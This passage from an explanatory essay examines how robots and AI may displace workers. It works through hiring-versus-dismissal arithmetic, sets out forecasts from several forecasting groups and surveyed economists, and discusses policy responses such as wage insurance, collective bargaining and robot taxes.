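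| Customers buy much more when prices fall | 4 | 4.5 | +5 |
| Robots can also do two of the three new jobs | 4 | 1 | −30 |

In the last row, each robot eliminates no more jobs than before, but the net loss triples because robots also take most of the new work.

The industries matter because the American estimate comes largely from places that made cars, while many of the newer robots are meant for warehouses or homes. Growth in online shopping may offset some of the displacement in warehouses. A robot that folds towels at home displaces a worker only if the family used to pay someone to fold them.

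Simple multiplication can therefore overestimate or underestimate later effects. It is most reliable for a modest increase in the number of ordinary factory robot arms, and least reliable for robots that can also do the other jobs displaced workers would move into.

### When robots outpace departures

The speed of the change determines who bears the loss. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 4 per cent of them leave each year to retire or do something else, and demand for the work is steady.

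| Jobs taken by robots in a year | Workers who leave | People hired | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 (3%) | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 (4%) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 (10%) | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If the occupation shrinks by 3 per cent a year, 859 people are left after five years, and employers have dismissed no one. They hire about 47 people in that time instead of 200. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a year, 590 people are left after five years, and employers have dismissed about 246.

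A factory that installs all of its robots in a single year may dismiss people even if the occupation as a whole is shrinking slowly. Fewer people also leave voluntarily when other jobs are scarce, so dismissals can begin when an occupation is shrinking more slowly.

People entering the workforce lose out before existing workers because not hiring is the cheapest way to cut staff. It requires no severance pay and rarely breaks a union agreement. Existing workers also know the plant and can move to tasks the robot cannot do. In Germany, more than half of the factory jobs lost to robots were jobs that young people never got. Displacement should therefore reduce hiring before it causes layoffs.

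But a fall in hiring can have other causes, as research on office software illustrates. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI fell by 13 per cent relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers used the software.

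### What forecasters expect

Many of the most dramatic forecasts concern software alone. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecast dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect software that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an outside estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

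A panel of AI experts surveyed in June 2026 expected much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it came, expected it around 2050. The survey defined AGI by non-physical work, so neither forecast gives a date for robots that can do manual jobs. Better software could improve how robots move and help engineers design them, but somebody would still have to make the motors and hands.

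An older survey, from 2023, included physical work. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, as Karger and colleagues report. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. Since the two questions describe nearly the same event, the gap shows that the answers depend heavily on wording, and neither date deserves much confidence. The survey also came before most of the recent progress in robot learning.

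Karger and colleagues asked economists about a "rapid" scenario in which by 2030 robots could help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as a person. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The median economist expected the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 per cent in 2025 to 11 per cent in 2050, or to 8 per cent in the rapid scenario.

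Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines many forecasters' predictions about the effects of both software and robots. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast was that the number of American labourers and movers would fall by 6.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, with a larger fall of 10.4 per cent for software developers. The forecasters were very unsure about labourers and movers. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from a fall of 22.6 per cent to a rise of 6.5 per cent.

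In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoid robots as still experimental because they are slow, expensive, and immature in perception and dexterity. But Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost certainly be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030.

Converting these forecasts into yearly rates makes it possible to compare them with the 4 per cent of workers who leave in the example.

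| Forecast or past case | Total change | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economists: trades and industrial jobs, 2025–50 | 13% to 11% of the labour force | −0.7% |
| The same in the rapid scenario | 13% to 8% of the labour force | −1.9% |
| Metaculus: labourers and movers, 2025–35, median | −6.5% | −0.7% |
| Metaculus: the same, lower end of the middle half | −22.6% | −2.5% |
| Photographic processing workers, 2010–15 | −50% | −13% |

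(The economists' rates assume a labour force of constant size.)

None of the forecasts in the table would require mass dismissals if the jobs disappeared at a steady pace, but the pace may be uneven. If the fall from 13 to 8 per cent happened within five years, the yearly loss would be about 9 per cent, and departures would cover less than half of it. The last row is a real case, photographic processing. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus uses it to show how slow displacement can be, because the occupation took five years to halve even though its technology was more or less obsolete. But a loss of 13 per cent a year is more than three times the 4 per cent who leave in the example, so even a decline this slow could cause many dismissals. Photographic processing was a small occupation, and the same rate of decline in warehousing would affect far more people.

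Experts who agree on how capable the machines will be still disagree about the economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that this explained more of the disagreement about the long run than differing views of the pace of AI progress did. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined answers imply roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025.

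Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to take much longer to change. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. An employer that buys warehouse robots likewise has to redesign the building, satisfy safety rules and train people to handle failures.

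Their argument is strongest for existing firms. A new company can design its warehouse around robots and take customers from firms that have not changed. The same Metaculus forecaster expects such companies to need several years to displace their older rivals. That would be slower than the AI Futures Project's timeline for software, but it could be fast enough to cause layoffs at the firms that lose customers.

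### Choices before the answer is known

Better data would be useful whoever is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it has no data on how AI's productivity gains might differ by industry. Governments could ask large employers how many robots they use at each site, what tasks the robots do, how often people have to intervene, and how many hours of labour each unit of output takes. Hiring figures for the same sites would reveal displacement before layoffs did.

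Some good evidence supports help for displaced workers. Karger and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive on wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The research studied an American scheme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. The scheme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 a person and paid for itself.

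Wage insurance and retraining work only if there is another job to take, so they suit a future that resembles the past. Wage insurance also does nothing for young people who never found a job. Almost 72 per cent of the economists in the survey supported retraining, while 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent a job guarantee. Someone who expects robots to do nearly all manual work has more reason to favour income that does not depend on having a job.

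Bargaining can determine how a firm uses its robots and who gets the savings. Marciniak notes that a company can use higher productivity to raise wages, shorten hours, expand, or cut staff. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their contract, which runs until 2030, raises pay by about 62 per cent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can still introduce partly automated equipment, subject to protections for workers.

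Such a contract makes sudden dismissals less likely, and if robots prove less disruptive than feared, the two sides can relax it when they next negotiate. But it protects the people who already have the jobs. If it also keeps ports from becoming more efficient, the firms that ship goods and their customers pay more.

A tax on robots would slow adoption everywhere. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) work out how large it should be when a government cannot directly compensate the people who lose out. An income tax depends on what people earn, not on whether a robot reduced their pay. A robot tax can slightly raise the pay of affected workers, but it also discourages the use of some useful machines. Costinot and Werning use Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how robots affect wages to calculate that the best rate is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value.

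A 3.7 per cent tax on robots would hardly change an employer's decision. For the humanoid in the earlier cost example, it would add about 18 cents to the $21 cost of a human-equivalent hour.

The best tax rate on robots would not necessarily rise as robots spread. Costinot and Werning show that it can fall even while inequality grows, because it depends on how much one more robot changes wages. Their range of 1 to 3.7 per cent comes from estimates for past factory robots, so it is no more certain for general-purpose robots than the estimate of jobs lost per robot.

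Abbott and Bogenschneider, whom Karger and colleagues cite, make a separate case for changing how governments tax machines. They argue that existing tax systems favour automation because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labour, and they propose taxing income from capital at the same rate as income from work. If they are right about the bias, removing it would make sense even if robots turned out to do little harm to employment, because firms would no longer have a tax reason to buy a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces.
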